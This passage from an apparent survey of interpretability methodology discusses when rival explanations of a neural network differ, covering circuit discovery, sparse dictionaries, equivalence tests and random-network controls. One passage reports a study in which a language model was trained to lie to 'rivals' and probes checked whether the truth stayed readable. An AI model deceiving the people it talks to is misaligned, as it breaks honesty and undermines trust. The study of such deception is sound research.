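By the Leibnizian principle, the rival explanations "x1 is the cause" and "x2 is the cause" differ in substance. They fit the permitted experiments equally well because those experiments never change one input without the other. A single run on (1, 0) would distinguish them.

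## Mechanisms that change with word position and subject matter

Some experiments should get different explanations because the network does different things in them. The best candidates are experiments on different words of a sentence, or on texts about different subjects. Their results differ, so the Leibnizian principle doesn't require the same mechanism for both. But we may still not need two explanations if one longer explanation with a condition, such as "at the ends of a list do X, in the middle do Y", covers both experiments.

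### What pooling over word positions hides

A transformer applies the same heads and feed-forward layers at every word, but a head may matter at only one of them. Automatic circuit searches usually ignore this. They estimate each connection's effect at each word, add up the estimates, and keep or drop the connection everywhere. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, illustrate the problem with invented scores:

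| Connection | Effect at word 1 | Effect at word 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 100 | −100 | 0 |
| Q | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| R | −10 | 12 | 2 |

P has by far the largest effects, but they cancel out, so it ranks last. The ranking can also mislead when no effects cancel. For example, a connection with an effect of 2 at one word and 0 at the other ranks below one with an effect of 1.5 at both.

Two rankings of GPT-2's connections on the name task, one that let effects at different word positions cancel and one that did not, differed by 17.1% in their top 1% of connections. Lists made in the same way from different prompts differed by only 3.9%. Favouring small effects at many words over a large effect at one changed the list by a similar amount.

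Haklay and colleagues' method scores each connection separately at each position. It also scores the connections through which attention carries information from an earlier word to a later one. Prompts vary in length, so the fifth word may be a name in one and a verb in another. The method therefore divides every prompt into labelled spans and adds up scores only within a span. For example, "war" and "Black Plague" both fill the subject span in sentences about how long something lasted.

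A language model can choose the spans, and it did better when the researchers told it which words most affected the network under study. One prompt for the year task is "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17". The language model put "17" and "41" in separate spans, as a human had, when it was given that information. Without the information, it kept the four digits together, and the smaller circuits were less faithful.

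On the year task, position-aware circuits matched the faithfulness of pooled ones with orders of magnitude fewer connections. They were also much smaller on the name task and on a test of gender bias. Some of the difference in size is automatic, because a pooled circuit must keep each connection at every word. But a pooled circuit also implies that each connection matters at every word, and these results suggest that most matter only at some words.

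A position-aware circuit is a single explanation with conditions in it. Removing a head's output at the second "John" and removing it at "store" are different procedures, and one diagram can predict both results. The method has trouble when the spans change order, so Haklay and colleagues had to search separately on prompts where the repeated name comes first and prompts where it comes second. Putting both names in one span would have avoided this but mixed their signals. Getting two circuits this way isn't by itself evidence of two mechanisms.

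### Three ways to find an item in a list

Sometimes a network shifts gradually from one mechanism to another. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) studies how language models answer questions about lists such as "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea." Earlier work suggested that when a model is asked what Tim loves, it works out that Tim is fourth and retrieves the fourth item. The paper compares this with two other possibilities. The model might look for the item attached to the name "Tim", or it might already hold a pointer to "tea".

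They tested this by patching the activation at the last word from a second prompt. That prompt reads "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea," and asks what Ann loves. The original prompt still asks about Tim, so its normal answer is "tea". After the patch, each mechanism predicts a different answer:

| What the patched activation carries | Predicted answer |
|---|---|
| A position: second | jam |
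| A name: Ann | ale |
| A pointer to the answer: pie | pie |

In Gemma-2-2B, with lists of 20 groups of three items, position almost entirely determined the answer at the beginning and end of the list. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of answers. Most of the unexplained answers were near the predicted position, as though the model's information about position were only approximate. The other two mechanisms made up for this. The pointer mattered most when the answer came first in its group, and the attached item mattered most when the answer came last.

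Gur-Arieh and colleagues then combined all three in one formula. Let p, n and t be the places in the list picked out by the position, the name and the pointer. The score of the item at place i is

score(i) = w × B(i, p) + (a(n) if i = n) + (b(t) if i = t)

B is a bell curve centred on p, and the curve is wider for places in the middle of the list. The weights a and b also depend on the place. The researchers fitted the formula to 70% of their patching results and used the rest for validation and testing. The formula's predictions had an average similarity of 0.95 to the model's probabilities, where 1 is a perfect match. An exact position alone scored 0.44, slightly worse than treating all items as equally likely. That comparison is a little unfair to the older view, because position alone scores between 0.69 and 0.84 when blurred in the same way.

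This example shows how a larger explanation can restore a single account. The place in the list is known before the model runs, and the formula predicts results for combinations of places it wasn't fitted to. The researchers found the same mixture in nine models with between 2 and 72 billion parameters. However, the formula describes averages over 150 patches for each combination of places, so it may not hold for every prompt.

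### One task, several circuits

A circuit search on mixed data can combine two mechanisms without anyone noticing. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) ran separate searches in Llama-3.1-8B on addition problems, on questions about lists of objects in boxes, and on an equal mixture of the two. The table shows the faithfulness of each circuit.

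| Search data | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on lists |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Lists | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit does well on both tasks, but it mostly combines the addition and list circuits. Of its connections, 15% appear only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the list circuit and 28% in both. It correctly identifies which connections matter but leaves out the condition that specifies when each one does.

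Rai and colleagues then looked for the same problem within single tasks. They wrote variants of four tasks, for example with active or passive sentences, and tested whether a circuit found on one variant worked on another. Of the 136 pairs of variants, 43 had circuits that worked in both directions, 86 in only one direction and seven in neither. A one-way result might only mean that the easier variant uses part of the mechanism for the harder one, so the seven pairs that failed in both directions are the strongest evidence for separate mechanisms.

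In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first item in a list scored 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth. This result is more convincing because it agrees with the patching experiments on lists. The overlap between circuits is less informative. Its median was 0.45 for the seven pairs that failed in both directions and 0.54 for those that worked in both, while Méloux and colleagues got an average of 0.561 just by resampling the data for one task. Rai and colleagues allowed for random variation in their test prompts but not for variation between repeated searches, so some of the 86 one-way results may be noise.

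Different wording can have an even larger effect. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports almost no overlap between circuits for prompts written from different templates for the same task. The mechanism can also change while the components stay the same, and a diagram showing only which heads are involved would not show that change. Franco (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced the signals that heads receive in the name task. The prompts fell into clusters, and the heads received systematically different signals in each. When the prompts were in different languages, the models reused the same components, but the signals were often specific to one language.

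### Conditions that explain too little

A researcher can save almost any failed explanation by limiting it to the inputs on which it works. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, give a precise way to see what is lost by doing so. They trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers, x, y and z. A middle layer might have added x and y but not yet z, or y and z but not yet x. A combined algorithm uses the first order for some inputs and the second for others.

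They measure faithfulness by interchange-intervention accuracy. They also measure strength, the share of inputs assigned to an algorithm that specifies intermediate steps. Strength matters because an algorithm that computes x + y + z in one step matched the network perfectly at every layer, but has zero strength because it doesn't describe how the network gets the sum.

Combining algorithms increased strength. On a logic task with 64 possible inputs, one combination covered 75% of inputs with perfect faithfulness, while each algorithm in it covered at most 50%. With a faithfulness threshold of 80%, single algorithms did just as well.

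Pîslar and colleagues assign inputs to algorithms by checking which swaps succeeded, so the condition for each algorithm is a list of inputs rather than a rule like "when x is small". The list describes where each algorithm fits but gives no reason to expect that algorithm to fit anywhere else. To turn the list into an explanation, a researcher would have to find what the inputs have in common and test that on new ones.

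Rai and colleagues tried to find such groups automatically by clustering prompts according to which connections affected the answer. The clusters separated the two variants in all seven pairs whose circuits failed in both directions. For the other pairs, circuits found on the clusters were not consistently more distinct than circuits found on random groups.

### Superposition and local dictionaries

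The meaning of a direction inside the network might also depend on the subject of the text. One reason to expect this is superposition, which means storing more features than there are dimensions. For example, an activation with two numbers can hold three features if their directions are 120 degrees apart:

(1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87)

If only the first feature is active, the activation extends 1 along its direction and −0.5 along the other two. A later layer can ignore the negative values by treating them as zero. If all three features are active, they cancel to (0, 0), which looks the same as none being active. Superposition therefore works best when few features are active at once. Features that never appear in the same kind of text could even share a direction.

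Researchers often try to separate such features with a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rebuild each activation from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions. They usually expect one dictionary to work for every kind of text. In *A Gauge Theory of Superposition*, Hossein Javidnia instead gives each group of similar contexts its own description and measures how well the descriptions fit together.

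Javidnia collected about 200,000 activations from layer 16 of Llama 3.2 3B as it processed encyclopedia articles, web pages and code, and sorted them into 128 clusters. Each cluster has its own 32 directions along which its activations vary most. For 40 clusters, Javidnia also fitted a sparse dictionary, usually with 256 entries.

Translating between neighbouring clusters relies on activations near the boundary between them. Javidnia describes these in both clusters' main directions, fits a linear map from one description to the other, and keeps only the rotation. A second translation comes from comparing the two sets of directions without using the boundary activations. There are then three possible obstructions to a single global description:

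- **Jamming:** more features are active in a cluster than there are directions that matter for the model's predictions.
- **Shearing:** the two translations between neighbouring clusters disagree.
- **Holonomy:** translating around a loop of clusters doesn't bring a feature back to itself.

### A loop of three contexts

Suppose the clusters are news, forum posts and code, and each has two features related to quotation marks. The table follows an invented pair of features around the loop.

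| Step | First feature | Second feature |
|---|---|---|
| Start in news | speech | title |
| News to forum | another user's words | product name |
| Forum to code | text string | file name |
| Code to news | title | speech |

Each translation might look reasonable for texts near the boundary, but together they turn "speech" into "title". If we write the two features as (1, 0) and (0, 1), the first two translations keep their order and the last swaps them.

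Renaming the features cannot fix this. If we exchange the labels of the two code features, the last translation keeps the order, but the translation from forum to code then swaps them. No single dictionary that gives each feature one fixed identity can be consistent with all three translations.

The loop rules out a shared vocabulary, but we can still give one account of the network by making it conditional on the type of text. In that account, a direction marks speech in news, another user's words in forum posts and a text string in code.

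### What the measurements show

The evidence for jamming rests on a theorem. If k directions of length 1 lie in r dimensions, the sum of their squared overlaps, counting each pair in both orders, is at least k²/r − k. For the three directions in the plane, this minimum is 9/2 − 3 = 1.5, which is exactly the sum of their six squared overlaps of 0.25. Javidnia added weights for how much each pair matters to the model's predictions and proved that some interference was unavoidable in 34 to 36 of the 40 clusters, depending on the settings.

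However, a researcher chooses how many entries the dictionary has, and enough entries in a small space will inevitably overlap. The result therefore describes the fitted dictionary and doesn't establish how many features the network has. The jamming score also didn't reliably predict measured interference. The correlation between them was 0.63 in Llama but close to zero in Qwen 2.5 3B and Gemma 2 2B.

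The average shearing score in Llama was 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. The highest score in the main results was 0.37, but a separate stability test gives about 0.70 for one pair of clusters, and the paper does not explain the discrepancy. The average holonomy score across 84 loops was 0.55, where 0 means no mismatch and unrelated rotations give about 1. The average was 0.69 in Qwen and 0.55 in Gemma, and within Llama it ranged from 0.43 at layer 12 to 0.67 at layer 4.

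As a control, Javidnia replaced each cluster's main directions with random ones. The median shearing score rose from 0.21 to 0.64, and the average holonomy score rose from 0.55 to 1.00. This is good evidence that the learned descriptions fit together much better than random ones, but it doesn't show that the remaining mismatch comes from features changing their meaning.

The paper's holonomy score doesn't measure the round trip in the example. Javidnia computes it by going to the next cluster with the fitted translation and back with the other one at each step, then multiplying the resulting mismatches around the loop. If the two translations agreed at every step, the score would be 0 even if "speech" came back as "title".

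The score can also depend on arbitrary labels. Suppose a loop has two mismatches, a 30-degree clockwise turn and a 30-degree anticlockwise turn. They cancel, so the score is 0. If we reverse one axis in the second cluster's description, its mismatch becomes clockwise too, and the score rises to 0.71. Nothing in the network has changed, so by the Leibnizian principle this difference shouldn't count as an obstruction.

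The 32 main directions also leave out most of an activation's 3,072 dimensions. If every cluster kept all of them, translating between clusters would only be a change of coordinates, and in principle every loop would close. Any obstruction is therefore between simplified descriptions of the same activations. Such an obstruction still matters because an explanation has to simplify, but Javidnia didn't interpret the main directions or test whether any of them had different effects in prose and code. The paper offers a way to look for features whose meaning depends on context but doesn't identify any.

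### Dictionaries that depend on their training text

There is clearer evidence that the entries in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary depend on its training data. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) describes experiments on artificial activations whose true features were known. When one feature tended to occur with four others, the dictionary entries for those four absorbed part of it. When the correlation was negative, they absorbed a negative amount of it, and when there was no correlation, they stayed separate. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) reports that in GPT-2 the entries are organised around the most common short sequences of words or word pieces.

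But training a new dictionary doesn't change the network. Suppose "doctor" and "hospital" features always occur together in one dataset and separately in another. A dictionary trained on the first may have one joint entry, and one trained on the second may have two. As with the repeated circuit searches in GPT-2, saying that the network uses a joint feature under one dictionary and separate features under the other wouldn't identify any difference in the network.

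Dictionaries trained on the same data can differ. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the random starting weights. For one layer of Llama 3 8B, dictionaries with about 131,000 entries shared only 30% of their features. *FaithfulSAE* (2025) treats this kind of instability as a challenge to the idea that each model has one true dictionary. So if a dictionary trained on code shared only 30% of its features with one trained on prose, the low overlap might not be due to the choice of text at all.

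A researcher could test whether a direction's meaning changes by keeping the dictionary fixed and varying the text. If strengthening the same direction made a closing quotation mark more likely in code but a speaker's name more likely in news, the difference would come from the network rather than the dictionary, and "in code" and "in news" would be real conditions in the explanation of the network.

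## Telling a justified difference from a mistake

Explaining two experiments differently is justified when they differ in a result that bears on the claimed difference. The table applies this standard to the main cases so far.

| What researchers compared | What stayed the same | Further experiment | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two readings of neurons h and k in an XOR network | The network, its four inputs and every activation | Swapping one value of h separated them | Real rivals, and one is now ruled out |
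| Two sparse circuits from repeated searches of GPT-2 | The model and the task | None could show that the model had changed | Empty distinction, if each circuit is what the model "used that time" |
| Patching a whole feed-forward layer, or one direction in it | The model, layer and prompts | Reading the layer's output in ordinary runs | Different explanations justified, because the second patch created most of its signal |
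| A parity network run normally, or with a probe's direction deleted | The network and inputs | A new probe found parity in both | Mistake to say that parity was gone |
| Zeroing a connection that supplies letter positions, or using another string's values | The network, connection and strings | Not needed, since only zeroing spoiled the output | Different circuits justified, but one mechanism |
| One algorithm matched to a trained and to a random language model | The task and the flexible kind of map | New names separated the models | The first perfect scores were not evidence of a shared mechanism |
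| Questions about the middle or the ends of a list | The model and the kind of question | Patches for which each mechanism predicted a different answer | Different explanations justified, and one formula covers both |
| Clusters in *A Gauge Theory of Superposition*, before and after reversing one axis | The network and its activations | None could separate them | Empty distinction |

In both empty distinctions, the only difference was in something the researcher supplied, either the random start of a search or the sign of an axis. It therefore helps to ask first whether anything in the network's calculation changed. If something did, or if nobody knows, the checks below can help determine whether the difference in explanation is justified.

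### State the measurements and the tolerance

Joshi and colleagues group hypotheses into equivalence classes when the available experiments cannot distinguish them. They want researchers who estimate the effect of a perturbation to work out which other perturbations would have given the same measurements. For example, the two ablations of the earlier network with output 3a are in the same class until somebody records the hidden vector.

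How fine the classes need to be depends on what the explanation is for. According to Joshi and colleagues, sorting texts into two groups requires a description of the activations that is right up to a linear change of coordinates and a shift. Steering a model requires the right subspace for a concept, but not the right axes within it. Editing a piece of knowledge requires the individual elements. Two descriptions can therefore be interchangeable for sorting texts but not for editing knowledge.

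*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats an explanation as a statistical estimate, comparable to an average calculated from a survey. A researcher has to choose which questions the explanation should answer and how often each comes up, which explanations are allowed, and how to score a wrong answer. The error of an explanation e is then

error(e) = average over questions q of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

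where D measures how far apart two answers are. Interchange-intervention accuracy is one minus this error when the questions are swaps, all equally likely, and D is 1 for a wrong output and 0 for a right one. Once the researcher has made these choices, which explanation has the lowest error is a fact about the network. Nothing stops them from choosing questions that favour the explanation they like, but a reader who knows the choices can see that they did.

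These choices can change a result substantially. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* tested reduced versions of a network that recognises handwritten digits. One version kept the 256 of a layer's 512 neurons whose activations varied most. Each test replaced some of the kept neurons' values with their values from another image and checked whether the full and reduced networks still gave the same answer. They agreed in 99.0% of tests when each neuron had a 10% chance of replacement, but in only 68.9% when the chance was 50%. A claim that the reduced network is faithful is therefore incomplete unless it specifies how the values were replaced.

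The tolerance matters as much. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compared language models that differ in how they route each word to specialised sub-networks. Of 10 pairs, 5 counted as equivalent with a tolerance of 0.02 in the prediction error, and all 10 did with 0.03. The study also included a different kind of router that was expected to fail the test. Its error was 0.025 to 0.041 lower than that of the best other router, so at the study's most generous tolerance, 0.05, even these two would have counted as equivalent.

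A good tolerance is set independently of the results being compared. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) compared linear with non-linear probes using a margin of 0.03. This was twice a tolerance of 0.015, which it derived from how little the scores varied across the best three layers. When comparing two ablations, a researcher could use the largest change that would leave the model's answer the same, or the variation between repeated runs of the same search.

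### Test for equivalence

In an ordinary significance test, the researcher assumes that there is no difference and checks whether the data contradict this. Data from a small or noisy experiment seldom do, so finding no difference may only mean that the experiment was weak. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) describes the standard remedy, which is to assume that the true difference is at least as large as a margin δ, fixed beforehand, and check whether the data rule that out.

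The procedure consists of two one-sided tests. If d is the average difference and SE is its standard error, they use

t₁ = (d + δ) ÷ SE and t₂ = (d − δ) ÷ SE

A large positive t₁ rules out a true difference of −δ or lower, and a large negative t₂ rules out one of +δ or higher. The researcher may declare equivalence only if both tests succeed. With each test at the 5% level, this is the same as requiring the 90% confidence interval for the difference to lie entirely between −δ and +δ.

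Suppose two ablations change a model's score by amounts that differ by 0.02 on average, and that these differences have a standard deviation of 0.15 across prompts. The margin is 0.05. With 100 prompts, SE is 0.15 ÷ √100 = 0.015, so t₁ is 4.67 and t₂ is −2.00. Both are beyond the threshold of 1.66, and the larger of the two p-values is 0.024, so the ablations pass. The table shows how the result changes with the number of prompts if the average and standard deviation stay the same.

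| Prompts | Ordinary test | 90% interval | Equivalent within 0.05? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | no difference found (p = 0.51) | −0.031 to 0.071 | not shown |
| 100 | no difference found (p = 0.19) | −0.005 to 0.045 | yes |
| 10,000 | difference found (p < 0.001) | 0.018 to 0.022 | yes |

The ordinary test misleads with both small and large samples. It finds no difference with 25 prompts, although the true difference could easily exceed the margin, and it finds a real difference with 10,000 that is too small to matter. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), which had more than 11,000 paired trials, used an equivalence test for this reason.

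That study reported the smallest margin its data would support instead of fixing one. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calls such margins exclusion bounds, since they show only how large an effect the data rule out. In one of its replications, with 33 cases, the estimated effect was −0.082 standard deviations, but the data could exclude only effects of 0.427 or more, so the paper counts the result as inconclusive rather than as evidence of no effect.

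Passing a test on averages is not enough for claims about mechanisms, because the rule for neural networks applies to each input separately. If the differences in the example follow a bell curve with an average of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.15, about 74% of prompts show a difference larger than 0.05 in either direction, so the ablations are easy to distinguish even though their average effects are nearly the same.

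For a fixed list of prompts, researchers can compare the results on each one. To generalise to prompts they haven't run, they need to estimate the share of prompts on which the procedures differ too much. If a random sample of 100 prompts contains no such prompts, that share is below 3% with 95% confidence, because (1 − 0.03)¹⁰⁰ is just under 0.05. Showing that it is below 0.3% takes about 1,000 prompts without an exception.

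### Search for an experiment that separates them

The most useful experiment is one where the two explanations predict different results. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example. A network copies its input X, which is 0 or 1, to two neurons A and B, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. If we set either neuron to zero, the other still gives the right output. So the explanations "A", "B" and "A and B together" all pass the usual faithfulness test.

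Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help, because A and B are interchangeable and any rule that treats them alike will produce a tie. But if we set A to 1 while X is 0, the network outputs 1, whereas the explanation that leaves A out wrongly predicts 0. Setting B to 1 instead refutes the other one-neuron explanation in the same way, leaving only "A and B together". If at least one candidate fits every result exactly, more experiments can shorten the list of exact fits but never lengthen it. In a large network, however, nobody knows in advance which experiment will shorten it.

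Sometimes the missing experiment requires only a different set of inputs. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) studies a game in which a language model knows a secret bit and should report it truthfully to an ally but falsely to a rival. The true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same in conversations with allies, so training a probe only on those conversations does not determine which of the two it reads.

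Jayabahu tested such a probe on a version of Gemma-2-9B that had learned to always lie to rivals. On conversations with rivals, the probe's AUROC was 0.006. AUROC is the probability that the probe ranks a random example of a 1 above a random example of a 0, so guessing gives 0.5. A probe that tracks the prescribed answer should score close to zero here, because the prescribed answer to a rival is always the opposite of the truth. The low score therefore doesn't show that the model had hidden or lost the truth.

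Training a probe on both kinds of conversation separates the two labels, and this probe scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the truth was still readable. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the second probe had about twice as many training examples. The prompt also states the bit outright, so the probe may be reading a retained copy of it. Even with these limitations, the result contradicts the claim that the truth was gone.

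In the same study, two probes on Llama-3.1-8B both classified every held-out conversation with an ally correctly, but on the same conversations with rivals, one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986. The network and the prompts were identical, so the difference came only from how each probe had been trained. Someone who trained a new probe for each version of the prompt and compared only the scores could have mistaken this difference for a change in the model.

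Researchers searching for a separating experiment look at the results as they arrive, stop when they seem clear, and run more of whatever seems likely to fail. This makes ordinary confidence intervals unreliable, because they assume that the results don't influence when researchers stop or what they run next. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* instead uses confidence sequences, which are intervals that a researcher updates after every run. With a chosen probability, such as 95%, all of the intervals contain the true value, so researchers can check the results early and often without making the intervals less reliable.

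This protection makes the intervals wider. With 2,000 runs and a score between 0 and 1, the simplest interval for a fixed number of runs extends 0.030 either side of the estimate, while the simplest confidence sequence extends 0.070. A more refined confidence sequence uses an imaginary gambler who bets against each possible value of the score as results come in. It excludes a value once the gambler has multiplied their stake by 20 by betting against it. This makes the interval much narrower when results vary little. On GPT-2's name task, it extended only about 0.005 either side.

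The method also corrects for deliberately testing suspicious interventions more often. Suppose that an explanation always fails on a rare kind of intervention, which makes up 10% of the possible ones, and never fails on the rest, so its true failure rate is 10%. A researcher who suspects the rare kind chooses it on purpose in 30% of tests and draws the others at random from all possible interventions. The rare kind then makes up 37% of the tests, so the raw failure rate is also 37%. Multiplying each failure by 0.10 ÷ 0.37, the rare kind's share of possible interventions divided by its share of tests, brings the estimate back to 10%. The researcher finds failures sooner without overestimating how common they are.

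In the experiments, this kind of sampling was better at finding failures than at confirming success. For one reduced digit network, establishing at least 90% agreement took 131 runs with this sampling and 64 with ordinary random sampling. In a check of the method, the narrower intervals contained the true value in 93% to 100% of simulations. The paper describes this as always meeting the stated level, but 93% is slightly below the 95% used in its main experiments.

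However, researchers can't choose between explanations just by estimating precisely. The paper tested five GPT-2 circuits of 3 to 13 heads, and all five recovered between 95.9% and 97.2% of the normal behaviour, enough to pass a 95% threshold. The score also caps recovery at 100%, so it would miss the kind of overshoot that Miller and colleagues found when they cut the connections outside the name circuit. The paper acknowledges that it addresses how well researchers estimate a quantity, not whether that quantity captures the causal structure they care about.

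A search that finds nothing is better evidence if the same search can detect a known difference. Bayat Makou and colleagues checked whether their tests could do this.

### Check whether the two explanations are one

Some pairs of explanations agree on every experiment because they differ only in wording. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* proposes a formal way to recognise them. A network with a given layout of parts is an implementation of an explanation if the explanation correctly describes it under some permitted translation between the network's activations and the explanation's variables. Two explanations are equivalent if they have the same implementations.

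For approximate equivalence, the definition measures the distance between the two sets of implementations. Each network in either set has a gap to the closest network in the other set, and the largest of these gaps is the distance between the explanations. If the implementations were points on a line, at 1, 2 and 3 for one explanation and at 1, 2 and 5 for the other, the distance would be 2, because the largest gap is from 5 to the closest point in the other set, 3.

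In the XOR network, swapping the words "on" and "off" and adjusting the gates leaves the set of implementations unchanged, provided that the permitted translations include the swap. The distance is then zero, as it should be. Readings A and B have different sets of implementations. A network in which h is always 0 or 1 can implement A, where the cut-off is 0.5, but not B, because B's cut-off of −0.5 would make h count as on for every input.

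The definition compares two individual networks using only their activations in ordinary runs, which is a weakness. The two versions of the XOR network with different last steps have the same activations on all four inputs, so the distance between them is zero, even though a swap shows that one follows A and the other follows B. The definition separates the readings only because other implementations exist, so a comparison based on a few implementations could miss the difference.

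The definition also depends on which translations are allowed. If all are allowed, the theorem of Sutter and colleagues implies that almost any network for the task implements any algorithm for it, so all explanations become equivalent. The paper describes this as an extreme case and uses "compression" to mean the spread of an explanation's implementations. The more compressed an explanation is, the less we learn from its equivalence to another.

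Nobody can list every implementation, so the paper offers an algorithm called Congruity, which compares two networks without needing an explanation of either:

1. Make a variant of each network by changing parts outside its circuit, which should leave the mechanism alone.
2. Measure how well a linear map can turn one network's activations into another's, and back.
3. Check whether each network is at least as close to its own variant as to the other network.
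4. Repeat this n times, which gives 2n comparisons, and let s be the number in which the network's own variant was at least as close. The score is 1 − |s/n − 1|.

If the two networks share a mechanism, a network's own variant should be closer about half the time, so s is about n and the score is near 1. If their mechanisms differ, a network's own variant should nearly always be closer, so s is near 2n and the score is near 0. With 20 rounds, an s of 22 out of 40 gives a score of 0.9, and an s of 40 gives 0.

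The researchers tried this on networks whose algorithms they knew, built to decide whether ten numbers were a rearrangement of 1 to 10. They designed four methods based on sorting and two based on counting, and made 100 networks for each method. Pairs of networks with the same method had high scores. Pairs with different sorting methods scored 0.43 on average, and a sorting network paired with a counting network scored 0.01. On the name task, average scores were 0.73 or higher within the GPT-2 and Pythia families and 0.13 between them. This agrees with earlier studies that found different circuits in the two families.

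Congruity can't directly settle a dispute about one network, because comparing a network with itself reveals nothing. A researcher could instead build networks known to follow each of the two explanations and see which the disputed network resembles. But the first step still assumes that the researcher knows which parts are outside the circuit, and different searches disagree about that for GPT-2's name task.

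### Run the method on a random network

In 2009, researchers placed a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The analysis had tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from this study and recommends a similar control for neural networks: applying the whole method to a network with random weights.

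The researcher chooses a score for how well an explanation fits, such as a probe's accuracy. They calculate it for the trained network and for B copies with random weights. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as high) ÷ (B + 1)

With 20 copies, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048. With 100 copies it is 0.0099.

The paper applied this test to probes for whether a film review is positive or negative, at each layer of the language model BERT. The probes did much better than guessing at every layer, but the test could not distinguish the trained model from 100 random copies at any of them. Probes for word classes such as noun and verb did better on the trained model than on the random copies only in the middle layers. In Pythia-160M, a linear probe on the model's input representations of place names explained about 45% of the variation in the places'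 latitude and longitude. Passing these representations through random layers reduced this to 38%. The trained layers did a little better than the random ones, and the difference was clear by the final layers.

These results are consistent with BERT containing information about sentiment. Even a random network preserves much of the information in the words it receives, and a probe can find that information. The control shows how much of a probe's success comes from the network's training. This matters for the claim that a layer *computes* sentiment, but not for the claim that sentiment can be read from that layer. To separate these claims further, a researcher can randomise only some layers, shuffle the labels or use a partly trained model.

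False discoveries of this kind can remain after a test against fully random copies, although the paper says they cannot. Each test at the 5% level still allows a 5% chance of one. If a researcher tests 12 layers and the results are independent, the chance of at least one false discovery is about 46%. The usual correction divides 0.05 by 12, which requires a p-value below 0.0042. Reaching a p-value that low takes at least 239 random copies, so 100 are not enough.

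To test a claim that two procedures reveal different mechanisms, the control should be modified slightly to score how much the two explanations differ, not how well either one fits. If random networks produce differences just as large, the difference probably comes from the method. Makelov and colleagues used a related control, a direction taken from a random feed-forward layer.

Researchers can also randomise part of the method and leave the network unchanged. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) cites a study in which sparse dictionaries with random, frozen directions matched trained ones on three standard scores, so those scores can't show that a dictionary has found the network's own features. Researchers can't use either control to choose between two explanations that both do better than chance.

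### State the exception in advance

A researcher may accept that two procedures normally need the same explanation but want to make an exception for certain inputs. If they choose which inputs to exempt after seeing the results, they can nearly always find some that seem to justify an exception. If they try ten unrelated ways of dividing the prompts, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will pass a test at the 5% level, even if none of them matters.

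Researchers should therefore state the condition first and use it to predict results that nobody has yet collected. By this standard, the formula for finding items in lists does better than the combined arithmetic algorithms, whose condition is only a list of past successes.

Joshi and colleagues connect this to transportability, the study in causal inference of when an effect found in one setting will hold in another. They ask whether researchers could predict, before editing a model, which prompts the edit should affect. They note that edits often fail when someone rephrases the prompt. A researcher who can predict which rephrasings will fail knows something about the mechanism that can't be learned from a list of successes.

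*Position* (Lin and Liu, 2026), the paper on unstated assumptions from the first section, proposes rules for reporting such predictions. Authors should say in the abstract whether they are making a causal claim, explain why their experiment singles out the proposed cause, and list the assumptions behind that explanation. They should test each main assumption, analyze what happens if it is false, or describe a finding that would count against it. They should also say how their conclusions would change if the assumption were false. For a patch along one direction, it would count against the usual assumptions if the layer's output carried the signal only after the patch, roughly as in GPT-2's feed-forward layer.

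Lin and Liu audited 30 interpretability papers to show the need for this, and found that none had a section on these assumptions. Between 19 and 26, depending on how strictly one counts, used a performance score such as faithfulness to support a causal claim without stating the assumptions connecting the two. This problem was least common among papers on activation patching (2 of 7 on the strict count). Lin and Liu suggest that the debate over interpretability illusions has made authors in that area more careful.

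The figure of zero out of 30 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two people who coded the papers saw only titles, abstracts and basic details such as the year, and a section on assumptions would be in the main text. They also agreed only modestly about whether a paper disclosed its assumptions (a kappa of 0.26, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). A smaller audit searched the main text of ten papers and found no dedicated section either, but six of the ten discussed their assumptions in part. One person coded them, and Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately, so they don't present the audit as an estimate for the whole field.

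The audit by Joshi and colleagues has similar limits. It found that 53.5% of 186 claims could be read as going beyond their evidence, or 47.0% if phrases that may only be conventional, such as "the circuit", are excused. Language models labelled the claims, and people checked some of the labels. The audit treated hedged claims, such as those using "may encode", as if they were unhedged, so it measures what a hasty reader could take from the wording. The rate was highest in papers on circuit discovery, at an average of 64% of their claims, and lowest in applied papers, at 35%.

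Lin and Liu expect the objection that authors would fill such sections with standard phrases, and answer that reviewers should distinguish real assumptions and tests from a perfunctory checklist. One way is to ask for a number. If authors write "Replacing this connection's values with those from any other string will change the output by less than 0.01, and replacing them with zero will change it by more than 0.1," another researcher knows exactly which results would prove them wrong, whereas no result could disprove "Our circuit may depend on the ablation."

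## Does a network have one correct explanation?

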